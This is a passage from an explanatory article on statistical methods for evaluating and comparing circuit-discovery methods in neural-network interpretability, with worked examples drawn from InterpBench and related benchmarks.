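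Resampling tasks gives an interval for the population average. For EAP, the middle 95% of the resampled averages runs from about 71% to 98%. This interval stays below 100% and extends further below the average than above it, which suits the scores better than the t-interval. But it depends on the failures that happened to be in the sample. If the original ten tasks had included no failures, none of the resampled sets would have included any.

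Some researchers resample tasks and then resample prompts within each chosen task. This counts some of the noise twice, because the observed task scores already include the error from their prompts. If a method were equally good on all tasks, the double resampling would roughly double the estimated variance. For EAP, resampling prompts and runs as well as tasks only raises the bootstrap standard error from 7.4 points to at most 7.6.

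| What a repetition would change | Method | 95% interval for EAP's average |
|---|---|---|
| prompts | bootstrap over prompts | 85 to 88 at the widest |
| prompts and runs | bootstrap over both | 84 to 90 at the widest |
| tasks, prompts and runs | t-interval | 69 to 104 |
| tasks, prompts and runs | bootstrap over tasks | 71 to 98 |

### What to expect on the next task

An interval for an average can be narrow even when scores vary greatly between tasks. Medical researchers have the same problem in meta-analysis, where they combine the results of many studies. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compare two sets of studies, one of eight real trials whose results agree closely and one of 80 artificial studies whose results differ widely. Both sets have the same mean. They also have the same standard error, because the larger number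 of studies in the artificial set offsets their greater variation. A reader who saw only the averages and their intervals would think the evidence was the same.

A prediction interval describes where the next result should fall. The usual formula is

mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the mean. As the number of studies grows, SE shrinks towards zero but τ doesn't, so the interval never becomes narrower than the variation between studies.

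*Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) applies the formula to seven trials of steroids for nasal polyps. The average change in symptoms is −0.51 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.07, so the treatment seems to help on average. The prediction interval runs from −1.60 to 0.58, so in some settings the treatment may do nothing or make symptoms worse. The paper also examines 479 meta-analyses in which the average effect was statistically significant and effects varied between studies. In 72.4% of them, the prediction interval included the value for no effect.

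For EAP's ten scores, the formula gives 86.7 ± 2.26 × √(24.6² + 7.8²), or about 28% to 145%. The upper limit is even less sensible than the t-interval's, and more tasks wouldn't fix it. Averaging over more tasks makes the distribution of the average closer to normal, but it doesn't change the distribution of individual scores. With 1,000 tasks and the same mean and spread, the prediction interval would still run from 38% to 135%.

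*When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* points out that the formula depends on this assumption and calls its use of the t distribution an ad hoc adjustment. Higgins and colleagues use t with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies, while IntHout and colleagues use one fewer. For EAP, this choice changes each end of the interval by about 1 point, which is negligible compared with the error from assuming a normal distribution.

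Chebyshev's inequality, which Higgins and colleagues mention, does not need that assumption. It guarantees for any distribution that at least 95% of values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For EAP that is 110 points in each direction, a range so wide that it includes every possible score from 0% to 100%.

The observed range is more useful. If the next task is of the same kind as the first ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks, so it has a 9/11 (82%) chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the ten scores, 26% and 99.7%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 39 tasks.

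The 82% is also an average over possible samples. In 5% of samples of ten, the range would contain less than 61% of the population. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* similarly warns that standard prediction intervals need careful reading even when their average coverage is about right.

A bounded distribution, such as a beta distribution, would exclude impossible scores. With EAP's mean and standard deviation, a beta distribution puts the middle 95% of task scores between about 10% and 100%, ignoring the uncertainty in its fitted parameters. This range is too wide to be much use for planning.

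In *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose also reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies with a relevant benefit or harm. This suits a method that either works or fails. EAP scores above 95% on eight of its ten tasks, and the Wilson interval for that proportion runs from 49% to 94%. For someone deciding whether to use EAP on a new task, this interval is probably the most helpful of these figures, because it shows that EAP may work nearly always or only about half the time.

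### Are benchmark tasks a random sample?

All the intervals for a population assume that the tasks represent that population. Miller's formulas assume that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen collection. Nobody drew the tasks in interpretability benchmarks this way. Gupta and colleagues obtained 26 of InterpBench's programs by prompting GPT-4 and took the other 59 from TracrBench, an existing collection. EAP's ten tasks are the ones with the largest suitable circuits, so its intervals describe, at best, tasks with similarly large circuits.

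Higgins and colleagues address the same objection in medicine, where scientists design each study in light of earlier ones. They answer that the analysis only requires us to judge the effects exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, we expect the effects to be similar but have no reason to expect any particular one to be larger than another. If a known property such as circuit size is likely to matter, we can make this judgement only among tasks of the same size.

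This defence is reasonable, but it limits the claim. An interval based on exchangeability applies to new tasks only if they are as similar to the old ones as the old ones are to each other. Few people would treat a small network that reverses a list and a large language model that answers science questions as exchangeable.

Researchers can avoid the issue by limiting their claim to a finite collection of tasks. If they test a method on all 86 InterpBench networks and make a claim only about those 86, τ² drops out of the standard error because no task is missing. If they test a random ten of the 86, the part of the standard error due to task choice is only 6% smaller than for an infinite population, because √(1 − 10/86) = 0.94.

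### How many tasks do similar tasks count for?

The standard errors also rest on the assumption that scores on different tasks are independent. The 69 tasks that Gupta and colleagues added later include sine, cosine, tangent, their inverses and their hyperbolic versions, and also square root, cube root, square and cube. Judging by the descriptions, about 40 of the 69 apply one function to each element of a list separately. Since Tracr compiles such functions into MLPs, many of the networks for these tasks probably have nearly the same circuit. A method that finds the circuit for sine would very likely find the one for cosine.

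The loss of information depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores of two tasks from the same family. If every family has m tasks, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent tasks by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of tasks = T / design effect

Suppose a benchmark has 60 tasks in 12 families of five, and the correlation ρ between scores within a family is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 tasks give as much information about the average as 20 independent ones, and the correct standard error is √3 = 1.73 times the naive one. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much as 12 independent tasks, one per family.

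One large family of correlated tasks can reduce precision more. Suppose 40 of 85 tasks are element-wise functions with ρ = 0.8, and the other 45 are unrelated to them and to each other. The 40 have a design effect of 32.2, so they are equivalent to about 1.2 independent tasks, but a plain average gives them nearly half the weight. That average is as precise as an average of 5.4 independent tasks, so it is less precise than averaging the other 45 alone. Averaging the family first and counting it as a single task raises the effective number to about 46. It also changes what the average estimates, because element-wise functions now get 1/46 of the weight. This weighting seems better suited to a claim about the variety of mechanisms a method can recover.

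The same formula applies to prompts within tasks. If τ is 10 points, σ is 40 points and each of ten tasks has 100 prompts, treating all 1,000 prompts as independent gives a standard error of 1.30. Two prompts from one task have a correlation of τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 0.059, so the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.059 = 6.8. Multiplying 1.30 by √6.8 gives 3.4, the population standard error in the first row of the earlier table.

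Real groups usually differ in size, so Miller recommends clustered standard errors. For every pair of questions in the same group, these multiply the two deviations from the overall mean and add the product to the variance. On DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one. That is a design effect of about 9.3, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10, so the size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. With only a few families of tasks, even clustered intervals tend to be too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations of grouped questions.

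### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The most developed proposal for intervals in this field deals with the uncertainty within one task. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, published in July, starts by requiring researchers to declare what they are averaging over. The target is the expected value of a score between 0 and 1, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions:

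θ = E[Y(X, I)]

X is a random input, I is a random intervention and Y is the resulting score. For a circuit, Y can be the share of the original behaviour that returns when the model runs on an altered prompt with the circuit's activations restored from the original prompt.

Asiaee sets any share below 0 to 0 and any share above 1 to 1. This prevents a prompt with a tiny denominator from dominating the average. It also stops overshoots on some prompts from cancelling shortfalls on others, which lowers the average for a circuit that does both.

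The simplest interval in the paper comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, the half-width of a 95% interval is √(ln(40) / (2n)), which is 0.030 for 2,000 tests.

Researchers often check results as they come in, though, and stop once these seem convincing. Each check is another chance for an ordinary interval to miss the true value. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals. In 95% of studies, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, however often researchers check. One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes. With Hoeffding's inequality, this increases the half-width at 2,000 tests from 0.030 to 0.070.

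A second construction recovers much of that precision by imagining a gambler who bets against each possible value of θ. For each value m, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + λ(Y − m) after each test, where λ is a stake chosen from past results. If m is the true mean, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The interval contains every m for which the capital is still below 20. When scores vary little, the capital grows quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks fast.

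Asiaee tested both versions on circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. The betting intervals had a half-width of about 0.005 after 2,000 tests. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, showing that recovery was at least 0.90 took 102 tests with the betting version and 1,875 with the Hoeffding version. Showing that it was at least 0.95 took 357 tests with the betting version, while 2,000 weren't enough with the Hoeffding version.

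Across the experiments, betting intervals needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than Hoeffding's version, which ignores how much the scores vary. They would probably save little or nothing compared with a standard interval with a sample size fixed in advance, which also uses the observed variance. Their advantage over the standard interval is that researchers may stop testing whenever they like. In 500 simulated studies per setting, some with a check after every ten tests, the betting intervals reached at least their stated coverage.

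The guarantee holds only for the declared inputs and interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee simplified a small network for recognising handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and then swapped random units' activations between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network gave the same answer as the original in 99% of tests. When the chance was 50%, the same network agreed in only 69%. More tests wouldn't bring these figures together, because each is correct for its own intervention distribution. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting results under several such fixed choices alongside the main estimate, unless researchers average over them.

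The framework also has no distribution over tasks. A certified score for the IOI circuit gives no information about Greater-Than, and certifying ten tasks separately would give ten precise scores but no interval for an eleventh. One can instead treat each task as a single random draw and apply Hoeffding's inequality to the task scores. For EAP, this gives an interval of 44% to 100% for the population average. Estimating that average to within 5 points this way would require 738 independent tasks.

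## How should two methods be compared on the same tasks?

With ten tasks, the 95% interval for EAP's average was about 35 points wide. The difference between two methods can be far more certain than either average, because a task that is hard for both lowers both scores and has little effect on the gap between them.

### What pairing removes

When two methods run on the same tasks, one can subtract their scores task by task and analyse the differences. For scores A and B,

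Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the two methods tend to do well on the same tasks. These made-up AUROCs show how much difference it can make:

| Task | Method A | Method B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
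| Variance | 0.02125 | 0.02025 | 0.00025 |

The covariance is 0.020625, so the variance of the differences is 0.02125 + 0.02025 − 0.04125 = 0.00025. The standard error of the mean difference is √(0.00025 / 5) = 0.007, and the 95% t-interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05. Treating the two columns as scores from ten unrelated tasks would leave out the covariance and give a standard error of √(0.0415 / 5) = 0.091, 13 times as large. The interval would then run from −0.18 to 0.24, which includes zero, so A's lead would not be statistically significant.

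Real methods' scores aren't always this strongly correlated. On the ten InterpBench tasks of Geng and colleagues, the scores of ACDC and edge SP have a correlation of only 0.25, so pairing lowers the standard deviation of their difference from 2.24 points to 2.05. The paired calculation is still correct because the scores come from the same tasks. Using the same prompts for both methods, as Geng and colleagues did, can also cancel some of the error within each task.

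### Three tests, step by step

A significance test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the methods were equally good. The tests below differ in how much of the data they use.

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. It counts the tasks on which A beats B and treats each task as a coin toss. In the example, A wins all five, and the probability of five identical tosses is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

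The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the order of the differences:

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest.
2. Add up the ranks of A's wins and, separately, the ranks of its losses. The smaller sum is T.
3. If the methods are equally good, every pattern of wins and losses is equally likely. The p-value is the share of patterns in which the smaller sum is T or less.

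In the example, T is 0, and two of the 32 possible patterns are that extreme, so p is again 0.0625. If A had lost on task 2, where the difference is smallest, T would be 1 and p would be 4/32, or 0.125. If A had lost on task 3, where the difference is largest, T would be 5 and p would be 0.625. The sign test would give 0.375 in both cases.

The Mann-Whitney test is for unpaired data and ignores which score belongs to which task. It compares every A score with every B score and counts the pairs in which A is higher, with ties counting as half. The count, U, is 15 out of 25 here. Shuffling the ten scores between the methods would produce a count at least this uneven 69% of the time, so p is 0.69. Dividing U by the number of pairs gives the Vargha-Delaney A₁₂, an effect size, which is 0.60 here. AUROC is calculated the same way, but with the scores of true and false edges instead of the scores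 of two methods.

With five tasks, a paired t-test on the same differences gives p = 0.013, whereas neither paired rank test can give a p-value below 0.0625. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, nevertheless recommends the signed-rank test for comparing two machine-learning methods. With fewer than about 30 tasks, the t-test needs the differences to be roughly normal, but there are too few of them to check this. A few extreme differences can also inflate the t-test's standard error.

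Demšar also argues against counting only the wins that are statistically significant on their own task. If A beat B on every one of 1,000 tasks, but never significantly, the count would be zero, even though luck could hardly explain the pattern.

### Which test did InterpBench use?

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues compared five circuit-discovery methods on their 16 main networks and published a p-value and an A₁₂ for each of the ten pairs. They report using the Mann-Whitney test, but their numbers don't fit it. For ACDC against edge SP, A₁₂ is 0.541, which corresponds to a U of about 138.5 out of 256. If the methods were equally good, U would average 128 with a standard deviation of √(16 × 16 × 33 / 12) = 26.5. The observed U is only 0.4 standard deviations from that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.69, but the published p-value is 0.028.

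The published p-values fit the signed-rank test. With 16 tasks there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns of wins and losses, and four of the p-values equal 2, 4, 10 and 28 divided by 65,536, the exact signed-rank probabilities for T = 0, 1, 3 and 6. A fifth, 0.015503, equals 1,016/65,536, the probability for T = 22. The other five match the normal approximation to the test if one drops the tasks on which the two methods tie and, in two cases, corrects for tied ranks. Some statistical software switches to that approximation when there are ties.

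This is an inference from published numbers, but so many matches to six decimals are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The error is probably in the name of the test, not the analysis, since a paired test is the right choice for methods run on the same networks.

The table lists the ten comparisons from the smallest published p-value to the largest, with the method that tends to score higher named first. The last column gives the approximate p-value that a Mann-Whitney test would have produced.

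| Comparison | Published p | Holm threshold | A₁₂ | Unpaired p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge SP over EAP | 0.000031 | 0.0050 | 0.887 | 0.0002 |
| ACDC over EAP | 0.000061 | 0.0056 | 0.910 | 0.0001 |
| Node SP over EAP | 0.000153 | 0.0063 | 0.844 | 0.0009 |
| ACDC over node SP | 0.000427 | 0.0071 | 0.742 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG over EAP | 0.000648 | 0.0083 | 0.889 | 0.0002 |
| EAP-IG over node SP | 0.000979 | 0.0100 | 0.684 | 0.08 |
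| Edge SP over node SP | 0.015503 | 0.0125 | 0.645 | 0.16 |
| ACDC over edge SP | 0.028417 | 0.0167 | 0.541 | 0.69 |
| ACDC over EAP-IG | 0.099481 | 0.0250 | 0.555 | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG over edge SP | 0.307821 | 0.0500 | 0.514 | 0.90 |

### Correcting for ten comparisons

Eight of the ten published p-values are below 0.05, the level Gupta and colleagues used throughout. But if all five methods were equally good and the ten tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. These tests aren't independent, because each method appears in four of them, but the risk is still well above 5%.

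Holm's correction keeps the overall risk at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Six comparisons pass. The seventh, edge SP over node SP, fails because 0.0155 is more than 0.0125, so the procedure stops before it reaches ACDC over edge SP.

This removes Gupta and colleagues' finding that ACDC is significantly better than edge SP. The difference would not be significant even if they had planned only the four comparisons that involve ACDC, because its threshold would then be 0.025. The uncorrected result also depends on how one treats ties. The published p-value fits a calculation that drops six tied tasks and has T = 6 for the remaining ten, so ACDC would have lost between one and three of those ten. Demšar prefers to keep ties and split their ranks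 evenly between the two sums. Under that rule, the p-value would be about 0.02 if ACDC lost one task, 0.04 if it lost two and 0.08 if it lost three.

The A₁₂ values should be interpreted with some care because they ignore the pairing of scores by task. On the scale that Gupta and colleagues quote, 0.541 is below the threshold for even a small effect. But A₁₂ compares a method's lead with the variation between tasks, so a lead of 0.01 AUROC on every task would also give a value close to 0.5. The mean difference in AUROC, with a paired interval, would be more informative.

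### Does "not significantly different" mean "as good"?

ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly (p = 0.099), and Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG "is as good as ACDC for the tasks in the benchmark". A high p-value can't support that conclusion, because it may just mean that there were too few tasks to detect a difference. Gupta later summarised the results on his website as "ACDC works best", which the test doesn't establish either.

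A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Suppose one method's true mean lead is half the standard deviation of the task differences, such as a lead of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.10. A paired t-test on 16 tasks would then find a significant difference only about 46% of the time, and reaching 80% would take 34 tasks. At the strictest Holm threshold, 0.005, the power with 16 tasks falls to about 15%.

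When Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC and SP on a handful of tasks, SP seemed about as good as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues later compared ACDC with node SP on 16 tasks and found a clear lead for ACDC, which remains significant after Holm's correction. The two studies also used different tasks and reference circuits, so the larger number of tasks may not be the only reason their results differ.

*Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) recommends equivalence tests for showing that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would have no practical importance. The methods are equivalent at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for their mean difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

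In the five-task example, the 90% interval runs from 0.015 to 0.045. With a margin of 0.05, A and B are equivalent, even though the t-test shows that A is better. With a margin of 0.02, they are not equivalent. Equivalence can take many tasks to establish. If two methods are truly equal and their differences across tasks have a standard deviation of 0.05, a researcher needs about 55 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence with a margin of 0.02.

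Claims of equality are still common because they make a good case for a more efficient method. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components and keeps only the strongest links. The method needs no interventions or backward passes. The paper compares it with EAP and EAP-IG on 16 InterpBench networks and IOI, counting the edges on which each discovered circuit differs from the true one, and describes the result as "efficiency at parity of accuracy". An equivalence test would suit this claim well, with the margin set as the number of wrong edges that users would accept for the speed.

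### What later studies found about the same methods

Mueller and colleagues report no results for ACDC in *MIB*, so their benchmark can't show how ACDC compares with EAP-IG. Their results do show that the name "EAP-IG" is not specific enough, because it covers versions that perform differently. On their own network with known edges, the version that interpolates between activations has a higher AUROC than plain EAP (0.81 against 0.73), but the version that interpolates between inputs has a lower one (0.71).

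A paired test is possible for their CMD results on natural models. EAP-IG-inputs and EAP differ in seven of the 11 cells, and a signed-rank test on those differences gives a p-value of about 0.8, which is hardly any evidence that one method is better. Demšar warns that rounding scores to one or two decimals creates ties and reduces the test's power, and rounding probably produced some of the four ties here. Several cells also share a task or a model, so they aren't independent.

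The results of Geng and colleagues favour EAP-IG more clearly. Its circuits agreed with the full network more often than ACDC's on all ten InterpBench tasks. The mean lead is 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.7, and both the sign test and the signed-rank test give p = 0.002. EAP-IG beats ACDC on 12 of the 14 tasks when the four in natural models are included. ACDC beats edge SP on only four of the ten InterpBench tasks, and the signed-rank test gives p = 0.49, so its 2024 lead does not reappear.

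These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because none of the ten tasks is among the original 16 and the scores measure agreement with the network's answers instead of edge AUROC. A method can do better on one measure and worse on the other.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that ACDC far outperformed EAP-IG on their copying task when they compared circuits of the size ACDC had chosen. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to become faithful. This is a single task, and using ACDC's choice of size may favour ACDC, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. Together, the studies suggest that the better method depends on the task and the measure, so calling the methods equal overall would be misleading even if their average difference were zero.

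Compute also affects the choice. *CircuitKIT* recommends EAP-IG as the default and notes that ACDC needs one forward pass for every candidate edge. A user who follows that recommendation can accept EAP-IG performing worse than ACDC, as long as the difference is within some margin.

Some recent comparisons report figures that can't show how often one method beats another. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on known circuits to identify the true edges in networks not used in training. They tested it on 16 networks and reran the five methods from the 2024 comparison on the same networks. The new method's median AUROC was 0.946, and it fell to 0.926 when they removed the connections that let the graph network pass information between edges. But the two medians may come from different networks, so the same figures could arise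 whether the connections helped on nearly every network or on only a few in the middle of the range. The 16 paired differences would show how many networks the connections helped on.

### Comparing many methods at once

For more than two methods, Demšar recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether there are any differences at all. One ranks the k methods on each of N tasks and averages each method's ranks to get R₁, …, R_k. The statistic grows as the average ranks move apart:

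χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4]

On the ten InterpBench tasks of Geng and colleagues, the average ranks are 1.0 for EAP-IG, 2.8 for edge SP, 2.9 for ACDC and 3.3 for EAP. Their squares add up to 28.14, which gives χ² = 6 × (28.14 − 25) = 18.8 and a p-value of about 0.0003.

The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least this far apart:

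critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The value of q grows with the number of methods and is 2.569 for four methods at the 5% level. The critical difference here is 2.569 × √(20/60) = 1.48, so EAP-IG is significantly better than the other three methods, which don't differ significantly from one another.

Ranks don't reflect the size of a difference, so EAP's last place on task 97, with 26% agreement, counts the same as its last place on task 25, with 99% agreement. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) lists this as a limitation of the Nemenyi test.

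*MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, points out that the test can also miss real differences when there are few tasks. In Demšar's example, with four algorithms on 14 data sets, the Friedman test finds a significant difference, but the Nemenyi test finds none between any pair, because the best and worst average ranks are 1.18 apart and the critical difference is 1.25. Comparing the three tuned algorithms only with the untuned one requires three tests instead of six, and Holm's procedure then finds two significant improvements. A researcher who has proposed one new method should therefore compare it with each existing method rather than test every pair.

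Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, raise a more serious objection. The test's result for A and B depends on which other methods are in the table, because average ranks do. In one of their examples, A scores 50 and B scores 80 on ten data sets, and the scores are reversed on ten others. The two methods are tied overall, and every paired test gives p = 1. With three other algorithms in the comparison, the average ranks of A and B differ by 1.5, which exceeds the threshold of about 1.4, so the difference is significant under the rank test.

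The added methods can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues, B was truly better than A, and the sign test detected this 94% of the time with 20 data sets. When the comparison also included three much stronger algorithms, the rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. The gap between the average ranks of A and B had not changed, but the gap required for significance had more than doubled. They found the same problem in real results for seven classifiers on 54 data sets. One pair differed significantly in only seven of the ten possible comparisons that added two of the other classifiers.

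They also warn that a researcher can exaggerate a new method's lead over an older one by entering several weaker variants of the new method. The variants rank between the two methods on tasks where the new method wins, but below both on tasks where it loses. Interpretability benchmarks face this risk because they often include several versions of the same method, as *MIB* does with EAP.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend replacing the Nemenyi test with signed-rank or sign tests on each pair of methods, followed by a correction for multiple comparisons. This doesn't change the conclusion for the four methods of Geng and colleagues. EAP-IG beats each of the others on all ten tasks, so each of its comparisons has p = 0.002 and remains significant after Holm's correction.

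### The probability that a difference matters

Bayesian analysis can directly estimate the probability that two methods are practically equal. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on this approach for machine-learning classifiers, starts from the posterior distribution of the mean difference in accuracy, which describes how plausible each value is given the data. It then sets a region of practical equivalence, from −1 to +1 percentage points, and calculates how much of the distribution lies below, inside and above it.

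In the simplest version, with independent tasks, normal differences and no prior information, the posterior for the true mean difference is a t distribution centred on the observed mean difference, with the standard error as its scale. For ACDC and edge SP on the ten InterpBench tasks, the mean difference is 0.37 points in favour of edge SP and the standard error is 0.65. This gives a 79% probability that the two methods are within 1 point of each other on average, an 18% probability that edge SP is better by more than 1 point, and a 3% probability that ACDC is. These probabilities are more informative than the signed-rank result of p = 0.49, which is compatible with either near equality or a lack of evidence.

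The answer depends heavily on the limits of the region, though. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses the same limits of 1 point but acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct and that analysts have to set them from experience. With limits of half a point, the probability that ACDC and edge SP are practically equal falls from 79% to 47%. Researchers should therefore choose the limits before they see the scores, and they need different limits for AUROC or CMD than for accuracy.
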